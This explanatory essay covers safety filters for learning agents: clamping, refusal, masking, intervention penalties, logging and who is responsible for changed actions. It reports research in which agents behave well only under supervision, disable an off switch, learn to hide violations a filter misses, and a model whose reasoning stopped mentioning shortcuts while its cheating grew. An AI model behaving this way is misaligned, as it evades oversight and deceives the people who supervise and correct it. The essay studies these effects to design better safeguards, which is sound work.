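Putting the filter in the environment was clearly better on the three harder tasks without remedies, but with them, putting it in the policy worked about as well or better. The scores with remedies are somewhat inflated, since each is the best result from four penalty weights. Scores also varied a lot between tests, with a standard deviation of around 20 on the obstacle task.

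Building the filter into the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, because the computer has to work out how each correction depends on the proposed action. The increase was smallest on the obstacle task and largest for the quadrotor and the building. The penalty added no measurable time. It makes sense to start with the filter in the environment and try a modest penalty before building the filter into the policy.

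### When a penalty helps and when it hurts

In theory, an intervention penalty should not lower the best achievable score. Under an ideal filter, the agent can always propose the permitted action itself and get the same result without the penalty.

The penalty's weight matters a great deal. Without a penalty, A2C failed badly on the pendulum, scoring −177 while the filter intervened about 170 times per test. With a weight of 0.5, it scored −25 and the filter intervened less than once per test. With a weight of 2, it scored −156, hardly better than with no penalty.

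The TD3 agent on the pendulum already had almost no interventions, so a penalty could do little to reduce them. Even the lightest penalty slightly lowered the agent's average score, and the heaviest lowered it from −11.5 to −45.5.

The building task shows that an agent can need fewer interventions and still perform worse. As the penalty weight rose from zero to 1, the average number of interventions with TD3 fell from 17 to none, but the score fell from −16.1 to −23.1. This is probably because agents in training vary their actions at random, so an agent that works close to a limit keeps crossing it by accident and being penalized. It then learns to stay further from the limit than the task requires.

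A penalty can even increase interventions. On the obstacle task, where the best route passes close to the obstacles, the heaviest penalty lowered A2C's result from −19.5 to −56.1 and raised interventions from 57 to 100 per test. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results on this task to the difficulty of weighing performance against safety. They also note that A2C already did well there without help.

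An engineer should judge a penalty by the agent's task score as well as the number of interventions. It seems reasonable to start with a small weight, and to leave the penalty out if the agent rarely hits the limit.

### What goes into the training record

Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to record a corrected step, one of which uses a penalty. Suppose the robot proposes a speed of 3, drives at 1 and earns a reward of 5, and the penalty, if used, is 2.

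| Method | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 3 | 5 |
| Proposed action with penalty | 3 | 3 |
| Executed action | 1 | 5 |
| Both | 3, and separately 1 | 3 for the proposal, 5 for the executed action |

Recording the proposed action is the simplest method, and the theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes it. The method is accurate in the sense that proposing 3 does earn 5 under this filter, but it is prone to action aliasing.

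Recording the executed action credits the speed that produced the reward, but it gives the agent no information about proposing a speed of 3. Its critic has to estimate the value of 3 from examples at lower speeds, and if the estimate is too high, the agent will keep proposing 3.

Recording the executed action is also a problem for "on-policy" methods such as the widely used PPO, which assume that the agent's current policy chose every recorded action. If the filter randomly picks 0.2, which the policy almost never chooses, the method can't properly account for that action. "Off-policy" methods such as TD3 can learn from actions that something else chose.

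In experiments on a simulated quadrotor, Krasowski's group found that training agents on their proposed actions with a penalty gave the highest scores and the fewest interventions, for both projection and random replacement. These agents also outscored the average of the unfiltered agents. The penalty helped even though it was the same for small and large violations.

Recording the executed action, alone or alongside the penalised proposal, helped with projection but hurt with replacement. The researchers suggest that this is because replacement usually changes the action more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. They recommend using the penalty where possible, and recording the executed action only with off-policy methods.

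### Which actions the agent gets to try

An agent can learn only about the actions that the filter lets it execute, and clamping and rejecting produce different mixes of executed actions. Suppose the robot can choose a speed of 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 metres per second and its limit is 1. Its policy currently picks 0 with probability 10%, 0.5 with 10%, 1 with 20% and 2 with 60%.

| Response | Executes 0 | Executes 0.5 | Executes 1 |
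|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Refusal with braking | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Random replacement | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Masking | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Projection replaces every forbidden proposal with the action at the limit. The agent therefore learns much more about driving at 1 than at 0.5, which is a problem if 0.5 is the better speed. Projection may also reduce the agent's later options. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that executing an action at the edge of the safe set often leaves a smaller safe set at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, the agent had very little left to choose from.

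If the robot brakes whenever the agent proposes a speed above the limit of 1, the record fills with examples of standing still. Braking also produces aliasing, since proposals of 1.2 and 3 both stop the robot. But the robot gets less reward for stopping than for driving at 1, so the agent has a reason to bring its proposals under the limit. It has no such reason under clamping, where proposing 3 works just as well as proposing 1. Rejection therefore acts somewhat like a penalty, at least when the fallback action is worse for the task than the best permitted action.

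Random replacement takes the probability the agent gives to forbidden actions and spreads it evenly over the safe ones. This helps early in training but hinders learning later, because it still replaces some of the agent's steps at random after the agent has found a good plan.

Masking rescales the probabilities of the safe actions so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \text{ in } A_{\text{safe}}(s), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

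In the example, the safe options have a combined probability of 40%, so the mask divides each option's probability by 0.4. The agent's preferences among them don't change, and 1 is still twice as likely as 0.5. The record also needs no correction, since the proposed and executed actions are always the same.

Rejecting an action and asking a partly random policy for another has the same effect as this mask. If the filter keeps rejecting 2 until the robot proposes a safe speed, the robot will execute 0, 0.5 and 1 in exactly these proportions. Krasowski's group describes a 2018 version in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the filter executes the highest-ranked safe one. If no action on the list is safe, the filter picks a safe action at random.

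### Masks for speeds and forces

Masking is simple when an agent chooses among four options, but a motor command can take any value in a range. Krasowski and colleagues proposed the first mask for such actions, which rescales the full range to fit inside the safe one. It works only if the safe set is a box with the same centre as the full range, so it can't handle many real limits, such as a cap on the sum of a robot's speed and turn rate.

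Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended the idea to any convex set, meaning one without dents or holes. Their "ray mask" draws a line from the centre of the safe set, $c$, through the proposed action and shrinks the distance along it:

$$\tilde{a} = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a - c)$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{all}}$ are the distances from $c$, in the direction of $a$, to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full range. If the robot can propose speeds from 0 to 4 but may only drive at speeds from 0 to 1, the centre $c$ is 0.5. A proposal of 4 becomes 1, and a proposal of 2 becomes about 0.71.

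Different proposals always give different results, so this mask has no action aliasing. But it also changes harmless proposals; for example, 0.8 becomes about 0.54. This breaks the condition that safe actions pass through unchanged, and the same network output produces different speeds in different places. The argument about final performance still holds because the agent can choose any permitted speed.

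The researchers also tested two other masks. With the "generator mask", the agent chooses how far to move along each of several fixed directions, and the combined moves can reach only safe actions. The "distributional mask" applies the probability formula above to a continuous range.

They compared the masks with random replacement and with an unfiltered agent, using PPO and ten training runs for each combination. The tasks were steering around an obstacle, stabilising a quadrotor in two and in three dimensions, and making a two-legged robot walk within a power limit. Higher scores are better:

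| | Obstacle | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all actions permitted | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| Unfiltered agent | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | Not tested |

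The masks clearly beat random replacement on the obstacle and walking tasks and roughly matched it on the quadrotors. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking does better when the safe set isn't too small a share of the action space. The walking robot doesn't fit that pattern, since it had the smallest share and one of the largest gains. Its gain was probably large because most of its early proposals broke the power limit, so replacement made most of its movements random, which makes walking hard to learn.

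The unfiltered walking robot's score is misleading because its run ended as soon as it exceeded the power limit. With no limit, PPO did slightly better than the ray mask but used forbidden actions almost all the time.

On the walking task, training took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as without a filter, 2.5 times as long with replacement, and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. The researchers left out the distributional mask because it would have taken about 170 times as long.

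### How the ranking has changed

The first broad comparison favoured replacement. Krasowski and colleagues tested random replacement, projection and their box-shaped mask on a pendulum and a two-dimensional quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and running each ten times. Every filter kept the machine safe, while unfiltered agents still broke limits after their training had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement had the highest average score and needed far fewer interventions than projection. When training recorded only the proposed action, projection did much worse than replacement.

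The researchers advised against projection unless an engineer already had a suitable safety formula. Small rounding errors could leave the projection without a solution. Rejecting the action, using a fallback and applying a penalty was simple to build and performed among the best.

Later work has changed parts of this picture. Action aliasing explains well why projection performed poorly, and a penalty that grows with the distance addresses that cause more directly than the fixed penalty in the early tests. The newer masks are no longer restricted to boxes, and on two of four tasks they performed far better than random replacement. Oh and colleagues then proved that none of these gaps has to be permanent if the filter is ideal and training continues long enough.

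The ranking of these methods is unsettled because the studies compared different things. Markgraf and colleagues tested only projection, and Oh's group tested only fallback actions. The newer masks were compared with random replacement but not with projection or a good fallback. The missing comparison with a fallback matters because Krasowski's group cites a 2023 study of energy systems in which a fallback outperformed random replacement.

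Recent methods also train the filter alongside the agent. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a projection filter for machines whose behaviour nobody has modelled in advance. The system learns a model of the machine, and the filter keeps the agent away from failures and from situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. As the agent collects more data, the model improves and the filter allows a wider range of actions.

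This filter is neither fixed nor ideal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. An agent that trained under tighter limits may have learned habits that no longer make sense once the limits loosen. Eisele and colleagues therefore retrain both the agent and the filter from scratch in each round. On two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a robot walk, their method had at most a hundredth as many failures during training as established safe-learning methods, and scored at least as well.

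### Agents built on language models

Most of these results carry over poorly to language-model agents, because the filter is usually added after training. For example, an AI company trains the model, and a developer elsewhere later adds a $500 spending limit. The model never trained under that limit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will perform well under it. For such an agent, how the model responds to a refusal or an unexpected result in the middle of a task matters more.

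If a company trains a purchasing agent under a spending filter, action aliasing could well appear. The filter would reduce proposals of 800 and 5,000 dollars to payments of 500, and if the shop replied in the same way to both, they would earn the same reward. A penalty that grew with the amount over the limit would make the rewards differ. Refusal would also treat the two proposals alike, but an agent that bought nothing would presumably earn less reward than one that found a laptop for 480 dollars, so it would have a reason to look for one.

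Language models generate text partly at random, so they resemble the agents for which it makes little difference whether the filter belongs to the policy or the environment. Building the filter into the policy would also be difficult, because that requires a smooth relationship between the proposed and executed actions, and there isn't one between two different shell commands.

Masking may be the easiest method to transfer from training to deployment when the options form a list. A company can remove a payment tool from the agent's list during training, and a developer can do the same in deployment. But nobody can list in advance the safe options for the details inside a tool call, such as the text of an email.

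The experiments also give little guidance. Their agents controlled simulated machines with at most six numbers per action, under limits that were fixed or depended on the machine's position. An owner, by contrast, can change a spending limit from 500 dollars to 300 overnight. Even an agent trained under the old limit would then face an unfamiliar filter, unless it had trained under many different limits and been told which one applied.

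## Whether the agent comes to lean on the limit or work against it

An agent may come to depend on a filter to make its bad proposals safe. It may always ask for the maximum, because the filter trims any excess without penalizing the agent. Or it may try to keep the filter from intervening, either by obeying the limit or by hiding violations. Experiments with a simulated robot show that an agent can depend heavily on the filter, and that penalizing interventions can remove most of this dependence. Such penalties can also reward the agent for avoiding detection, but only where the filter can miss violations.

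### Taking the filter away

Yang and colleagues measured dependence on the filter by switching it off after training. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal on a flat map without touching obstacles or walls, and the layout changed every time. They trained one policy with a clamping filter, one with a penalty for unsafe proposals, one with both and one with neither. They then tested the policies on 1,000 random maps, running the two filter-trained policies with and without the filter.

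| Training | Reached the goal, filter on | Reached the goal, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The two filter-trained policies look equally good with the filter on, which hides the fact that one of them depends on it. When the filter was turned off, the filter-only policy did worse than the policy trained without a filter. This is probably because training penalized collisions and the filter prevented them, so the filter-only robot had no incentive to learn where the obstacles were. The unfiltered robot crashed often and learned a little from it.

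The penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Without a filter at run time, the policy trained with both the penalty and the filter beat the penalty-only policy by just eight maps in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The filter helped mainly during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning. It may also have made the policy more robust. When random disturbances were added to the robot's motion, the policy trained with both methods succeeded 91.7% of the time without a run-time filter, compared with 87.6% for the penalty-only policy.

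Even the policy trained with both methods failed about seven times as often with the filter off (7.3% against 1.0%), so developers who can keep the filter should do so. Yang and colleagues wanted to remove it because they were working towards a humanoid robot, where noisy position estimates and limited computing power make a run-time filter hard to use. Their robot, a Unitree G1, walked around obstacles without a filter even when its speed command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, which a policy trained with neither method couldn't do. They didn't try a policy trained with the filter alone on the real robot, so the hardware tests don't show which part of the training mattered.

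A developer can check for dependence in the same way, by switching off the filter in a simulator. The check is useful even if nobody plans to remove the filter, because protection can stop working unexpectedly, as it did on Air France flight 447.

### Asking for the maximum

A silent clamp can also hide how much an agent is asking for. Suppose a company trains an agent to choose how much to spend on advertising, and a filter silently caps every payment at 500 dollars. Because of action aliasing, proposals of 800 and 50,000 dollars both lead to the same 500-dollar payment in training, so the agent has no reason to prefer the smaller one. The owner sees a series of 500-dollar payments. If the campaign does well and the owner raises the limit to 10,000 dollars, the first proposal leads to a payment of 800 dollars and the second to a payment of 10,000.

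| Proposed | Paid under a 500-dollar limit | Paid under a 10,000-dollar limit |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 500 | 800 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 10,000 |

This is an inference from how clamping works, not an experimental finding. Aliasing alone explains only why an excessive proposal wouldn't come down, but uncertainty about the limit could push proposals up. Suppose the agent earns more reward the more it spends. The limit is 500 dollars on three days out of four and 1,000 dollars on the fourth, and the agent doesn't know which limit applies that day.

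| Proposed | Average payment if the filter clamps | Average payment if the filter refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 625 | 250 |
| 50,000 | 625 | 0 |

Under clamping, the agent gets the smaller of its proposal and the limit, so it never loses by asking for more. If excessive proposals are refused instead, the agent gets nothing for exceeding the limit and does best by proposing exactly the limit, 500.

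Many real agents face other constraints besides the limit. A laptop has a listed price, and a shop won't accept 50,000 dollars for it. A language model also has a rough idea of what things cost from its training text. The risk is therefore greatest for agents that train under the clamp and set amounts freely, such as the size of a trade. Before raising a limit, an owner can check a log of the amounts the agent proposed, rather than the amounts it paid. If the log shows requests for 50,000 dollars, the agent needs retraining before it gets a higher limit.

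### Why some learners ignore the filter

Whether an agent adapts to a filter at all depends on how it learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied this by adding one item to the standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem:

$$(S, A, T, P_A, r, \gamma)$$

The new item, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, is the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Langlois and Everitt call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. If nothing interferes with the agent, $P_A$ equals the policy. A filter, a person who interrupts the agent, or a faulty motor changes $P_A$. Because $P_A$ depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it proceed.

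Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action in each state from this equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

The filter doesn't appear in this equation. In Langlois and Everitt's version, $a$ is the executed action, and the maximum on the right is taken as if the agent could execute any action at the next step. They proved that the agent ends up with the policy that would be best if there were no filter. It has no incentive to get around the filter, because its estimates ignore the filter.

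Sarsa, a related method, replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action. In "virtual" Sarsa, this is an action the agent would propose, and the agent again learns as if there were no filter. In "empirical" Sarsa, it is the action actually executed, so the agent takes future interventions into account but not the present one. It avoids situations where it expects to be overruled, but still proposes the forbidden action if it ends up in one.

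Evolution strategies instead try out many slightly different policies and favour those that collect the most reward in total. This requires no assumption about where the reward comes from, so the agent adapts to the filter in whatever way increases its total reward. It may move to places where the filter interferes less, such as out of a supervisor's sight, or change its behaviour so that the filter lets it through.

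If Q-learning records the proposed action instead of the executed one, the filter becomes part of the agent's environment, and the agent adapts to it.

The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to execute every action again and again in every state. Many safety filters break this condition because a strict filter never executes a forbidden action, which leaves the agent to guess that action's value. The result therefore applies better to occasional interruptions than to hard limits.

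### Oversight, an off switch and a bottle of whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the four learners in three small simulated worlds. In one, the agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or for real, but 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. The reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit in either case.

| | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| In simulation | 0 | 1 |
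| For real | 2 | 3 |

Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor checks what it would do in simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes it abort the real task, for a penalty of 3. An honest agent that chooses the real task and always completes it would earn 1.8 on average. The averages below follow from the same rules.

| Learner | Choice | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour for real | Average reward |
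|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each learner reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning kept getting caught because it attributed the loss of 3 to aborting rather than to the attempted exploit. Empirical Sarsa learned that the real task ended badly and retreated to the unsupervised simulation. Evolution strategies found the policy with the most reward, which behaves well where the supervisor looks and exploits the flaw where it matters.

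Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring learners may be preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. This is a good argument as long as the supervisor stays. If the supervisor left, the Q-learning agent would actually exploit the flaw almost every time. An agent that takes no account of oversight doesn't work against it, but may depend on it completely.

The other two worlds were grids on which the agent had to reach a goal. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent on the way unless the agent had disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random.

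| Learner | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No learner handled both the off switch and the whisky correctly. Both change the agent's actions, so a learner that ignores such changes accepts interruption but also fails to protect itself from damage. A factory robot that learned this way would leave its emergency stop alone, but it might also wear out a motor because it couldn't foresee how the wear would affect its later movements.

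A developer can avoid this trade-off by treating the two kinds of change differently. With Q-learning, the developer would record the executed action when a supervisor intervenes and the proposed action when the whisky takes effect. The agent should then leave the switch alone and avoid the bottle. This works only if the effect to be learned depends on what the agent would do in its current state, so it can't cover a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

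These learners stored a separate value for every action in a tiny world or searched over very simple policies, so the results don't transfer directly to large neural networks. Developers usually train language-model agents by reinforcing whatever the model wrote in attempts that scored well. This reinforces the actions the model proposed, based on total reward, so such agents probably resemble evolution strategies more than Q-learning. If so, they would tend to adapt to a filter that was present in training.

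Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on text versions of the two grid worlds, among others, without training them on the task or describing its rules. All four did nearly perfectly in the whisky world. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the highest possible safety score, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored below zero. But the Qwen model's reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked into the tile, was shut down, and concluded that the object "must have been picked up". From the score alone, a developer would have thought that the model accepted being interrupted.

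In another of their tests, the models took a forbidden shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, so they were neither obeying the supervisor nor hiding what they did. When Çağatan and Zhao further trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between that reward and the intended behaviour widened. The models tested are small or no longer current, and the researchers deliberately withheld the rules, so the results are weak evidence of how a current agent would treat a limit it had been told about.

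### When a penalty rewards hiding

An intervention penalty gives the agent a reason to keep the filter from acting, which it can do either by obeying the limit or by breaking it undetected. Suppose the agent's reward is 6 for obeying and 10 for an undetected violation. If the filter catches the violation, it clamps the action, which reduces the reward to 6, and may also deduct a penalty of 4.

| Share of violations caught | Value of trying, no penalty | Value of trying, penalty of 4 |
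|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 8.8 | 7.6 |

Without a penalty, the agent loses nothing by attempting a violation, even if the filter catches every one. With a penalty, obvious violations leave the agent much worse off than obeying, but it still gains from a kind that the filter catches only 30% of the time. The penalty also doubles the agent's gain from switching from obvious violations to hidden ones, from 2.4 to 4.8. Training would then tend to remove the violations that the developer can see and keep the others. A larger penalty helps, but with a penalty of 36 the agent would still gain from any violation that the filter caught less than 10% of the time.

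A filter that compares a robot's speed with an exact limit is in the top row of the table. The agent can't make a violation harder to catch, so the penalty only trains it to obey. That is probably why the penalty worked so well for Yang and colleagues, whose simulator had the exact positions of the robot and the obstacles. The lower rows apply to filters that check something uncertain, such as whether an email is deceptive. They can also apply to an exact check of the wrong quantity. For example, a filter that limits each order to 500 dollars reads every price correctly but doesn't detect when the agent splits one purchase into two orders.

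Agents sometimes learn to exploit a filter's mistakes. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, published in 2018, in which an agent learned to defeat a filter that was a trained model.

Google found a similar effect in a model's written reasoning, the text the model produces before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without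 the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. The comparison with action filters is limited because Google analysed one small run that wasn't part of any production model, and because the penalty acted on what the model wrote about its behaviour, whereas an action filter checks the behaviour itself. A purchasing agent can't get past a 500-dollar limit by failing to mention it. The finding is most relevant to filters that rely on an agent's explanation, such as a classifier that reads why the agent wants to delete a folder. Developers who use such a filter would do better to keep its verdicts out of the reward, or at least to check the agent's actions separately.

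Penalties of this kind aren't always harmful. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier study of reasoning models, found that adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the reward could make agents more capable and better aligned if training optimised against the monitor only lightly. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that a monitor that works early in training may miss most cheating later, once the model has learned what the monitor overlooks.

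Hu and colleagues propose an alternative to the penalty. When a monitor catches the model cheating, training stores what the model learns from that attempt in a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes at the end. In tests with small models and simple monitors, this prevented cheating, including some that the monitors couldn't detect, and the models still learned the task. A similar method might work for clamped actions, by deleting whatever the agent learned from steps that the filter changed. This is speculative, because the experiments tested cheating on tasks, not limits on actions.

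### What a reason gives away

An agent can learn something about where a limit is from the explanation for a refusal. Whether this is a problem depends on what the limit is for. If an owner has set a budget of 500 dollars and the agent responds to a refusal by finding a laptop for 499, it has done what the owner wanted. But suppose a bank holds transfers above 10,000 dollars because large transfers are more often fraudulent. An agent that learns the figure and proposes 9,900 has avoided the check without making the transfer any less suspicious.

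Withholding the reason may not keep the limit secret for long. An agent can often infer a fixed limit from a few refusals, and a clamp reveals it immediately if the agent can see the amount paid.

A safer approach is to set conditions that the agent can meet only by doing the right thing. The filter that Sankar and colleagues built for simulated customer service takes its facts from the company's database rather than from what the agent writes. When an action needs the customer's approval, the approval covers only that exact action and works only once. An agent that learns an exchange needs approval therefore has to ask the customer, because claiming that the customer has already approved it gains nothing.

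Their results also show how different models use a reason. The table compares refusals without and with one.

| Model | Blocked calls per denied action | Denied actions later carried out properly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.4 → 1.4 | 5 → 5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.9 → 1.4 | 8 → 13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.6 → 1.5 | 9 → 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.5 → 1.2 | 9 → 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.8 → 1.3 | 3 → 10 |

When refusals came with reasons, the smallest model completed more tasks (45.3% against 41.4% without reasons), although it retried just as often and corrected no more of its actions. The largest model retried less and corrected more, which makes its lower task completion with reasons less worrying. The reasons also can't have caused 35 of its 43 failures on tasks it solved only without reasons, because those 35 runs included no refusals.

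Little of this looks like an agent working against its filter. Of the 1,702 calls the filter stopped, 551 were invalid, nearly all because agents tried to operate the customer's own device, and 338 were changes the customer hadn't confirmed. Agents that repeat such calls may not know what else to do. Repeated calls can still cause trouble if one of them gets through a gap in the rules.

These agents served simulated customers, and the coding agents in *Permission Denied*, which often kept running into the same network block, worked on test machines. Comparable figures for agents in everyday use are hard to find, although the companies that run those agents could compile them from their logs. To be useful, the figures would have to separate agents that repeat a refused call, those that change it to comply, and those that pursue the same forbidden result by another route. A simple count of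 retries would not distinguish an agent that went back to ask the customer from one that was looking for a way around the rule.

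## Who answers for an action that was changed or refused

If something goes wrong after a filter has acted, it is usually easier to work out who was responsible when the filter refused the action, because the agent's proposal is the only action involved. A clamp results in an action that nobody proposed, and if the agent isn't told about the change, its report of its work may be false. Developers can avoid much of this by logging and announcing every change. Even then, a large part of the responsibility stays with whoever chose the limits, as two UK regulators decided after a Citigroup trader entered an order thousands of times too large.

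### Who chose five chairs

The order for eight chairs at 100 dollars each, under a 500-dollar limit, has a different author under each response.

| Response | What the owner gets | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | Five chairs | Nobody chose five |
| Refusal | No chairs | The developer, who decided that orders over the limit lapse |
| Handing back to the agent | Eight cheaper chairs at 60 dollars | The agent, knowing the limit |
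| Asking the owner | The original eight chairs | The owner, by making an exception |
| Masking | Eight chairs from a list of affordable sets | The agent, from options the developer had narrowed |

The order for five came from the developer's rule for trimming quantities, so the developer came closest to choosing it. It seems fair to blame the developer for applying the rule to goods that people buy in sets, but not for failing to foresee this dinner.

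The developer also bears some responsibility for a refusal. If the chairs sell out while the order is blocked, the decision to refuse contributed to the missed purchase. But the chain of events is short. The agent proposed an order, a rule blocked it, and nobody bought anything.

Asking the owner to approve the purchase makes formal responsibility clearest, because a named person agreed to it. The approval means less if the owner gave it out of habit, as many users of coding agents do.

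### False reports and clean records

Suppose the filter silently cuts the order from eight chairs to five and the shop replies only "order accepted". The agent tells the owner that eight chairs are on their way, then orders eight matching cushions. The agent's report is honest, since it fits everything the agent has seen, but the owner will probably blame the agent anyway.

A developer can hide a change that the agent would otherwise notice. According to Anthropic, a hook in the Claude Agent SDK can replace a tool's result before Claude reads it. Developers can use this to remove sensitive data, but a developer who had also rewritten the call could show Claude a receipt for eight chairs when the shop had sold five. The SDK can also send a message straight to the user, so the developer could at least tell the owner about the change.

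Silent clamping can also hide a failing agent. Suppose an agent that pays freelancers starts misreading decimal points and proposes to pay $40,000 for an invoice of $400.00. The filter reduces each such payment to its $500 limit. No payment in the log exceeds the limit, and freelancers who receive an extra $100 may not complain. If the filter refused these payments, the freelancers would go unpaid and the owner would hear about it within days.

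These arguments apply more to clamping without notice than to clamping itself. If the filter logs both the proposed and clamped amounts and tells the agent about the change, the agent can correctly report five chairs, and anyone who checks the log will see the 40,000-dollar proposals. Announcing changes may also make them easier to accept. The racing drivers who felt more in control with a clamping filter could see each correction on their screens.

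Announcing a change to an action helps only if someone takes it in. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks in the UK, gives an example in its *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup's London trading firm. In November 2020, a software update meant only for clients' orders mistakenly added price limits to some of the firm's own trades, causing a minor loss. Nobody had told the trading desk about the update. A pop-up warned a trader that some orders would go out with a price limit, but traders saw that message often, and the trader closed it. The trader noticed the problem only because the orders were taking so long to execute.

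An announcement may also come too late to fix the result. An owner who learns about the five chairs can order three more or return the five, but nobody can take back an email that a filter has shortened and sent.

### What the record needs

To settle who was responsible, a record has to show what the agent wanted, what happened and what came between them. For the chairs, a sufficient entry could look like this:

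| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Eight chairs for 800 dollars |
| Executed action | Five chairs for 500 dollars |
| Rule applied | "Reduce quantity to fit limit", version 3 |
| Limit, and who set it | 500 dollars, set by the owner on 1 March |
| Who was told | The agent, with the shop's reply; the owner, by email |
| Who approved | Nobody; the rule applied automatically |

The proposed action is the easiest item to lose because a shop or bank sees only the executed one, so the filter has to write the entry itself. After a refusal, the entry records the executed action as "none" or the fallback action, and the other items stay the same.

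People change limits, so the history of a limit matters when deciding who is responsible for an action. The PRA found that Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed one size limit about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval the firm's policy required. Thirty-one of these changes raised the limit. The traders didn't know they needed approval. If an order goes through only because someone raised the limit that morning, that person shares responsibility for the order.

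The log entry "Approved by the owner" also gives too little detail. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, since many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that evidence of oversight should include the reviewer's name, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention and where problems go next. It would also help to store what the approver saw on the screen, because an owner who saw only "chairs, 500 dollars" did not approve buying five chairs.

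### A log that reveals tampering

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a filter for software agents that checks each tool call before execution and can allow it, block it or hold it for a person. The filter can't rewrite a call, so every executed action is one the agent proposed. Its record is also more useful in a dispute because neither side can change it without being detected.

The filter first extracts all the text in a call, including text nested deep in its arguments. It compares this text with 22 patterns of known attacks, such as a database query with an added command to delete a table, and then checks the call against the developer's own rules. If the filter holds a call, the agent stops completely for up to five minutes while a reviewer looks at the tool's name, the full arguments and the reasons for concern.

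Each log entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it. The fingerprint comes from SHA-256, a standard function that turns any data into a short code and gives a completely different code if even one character changes:

$$H_n = \text{SHA-256}(\text{entry}_n \,\|\, H_{n-1})$$

Here $\|$ means "joined to". If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used in entry 41, and an auditor can see where the chain breaks. The system also signs each entry with the secret key of the agent concerned.

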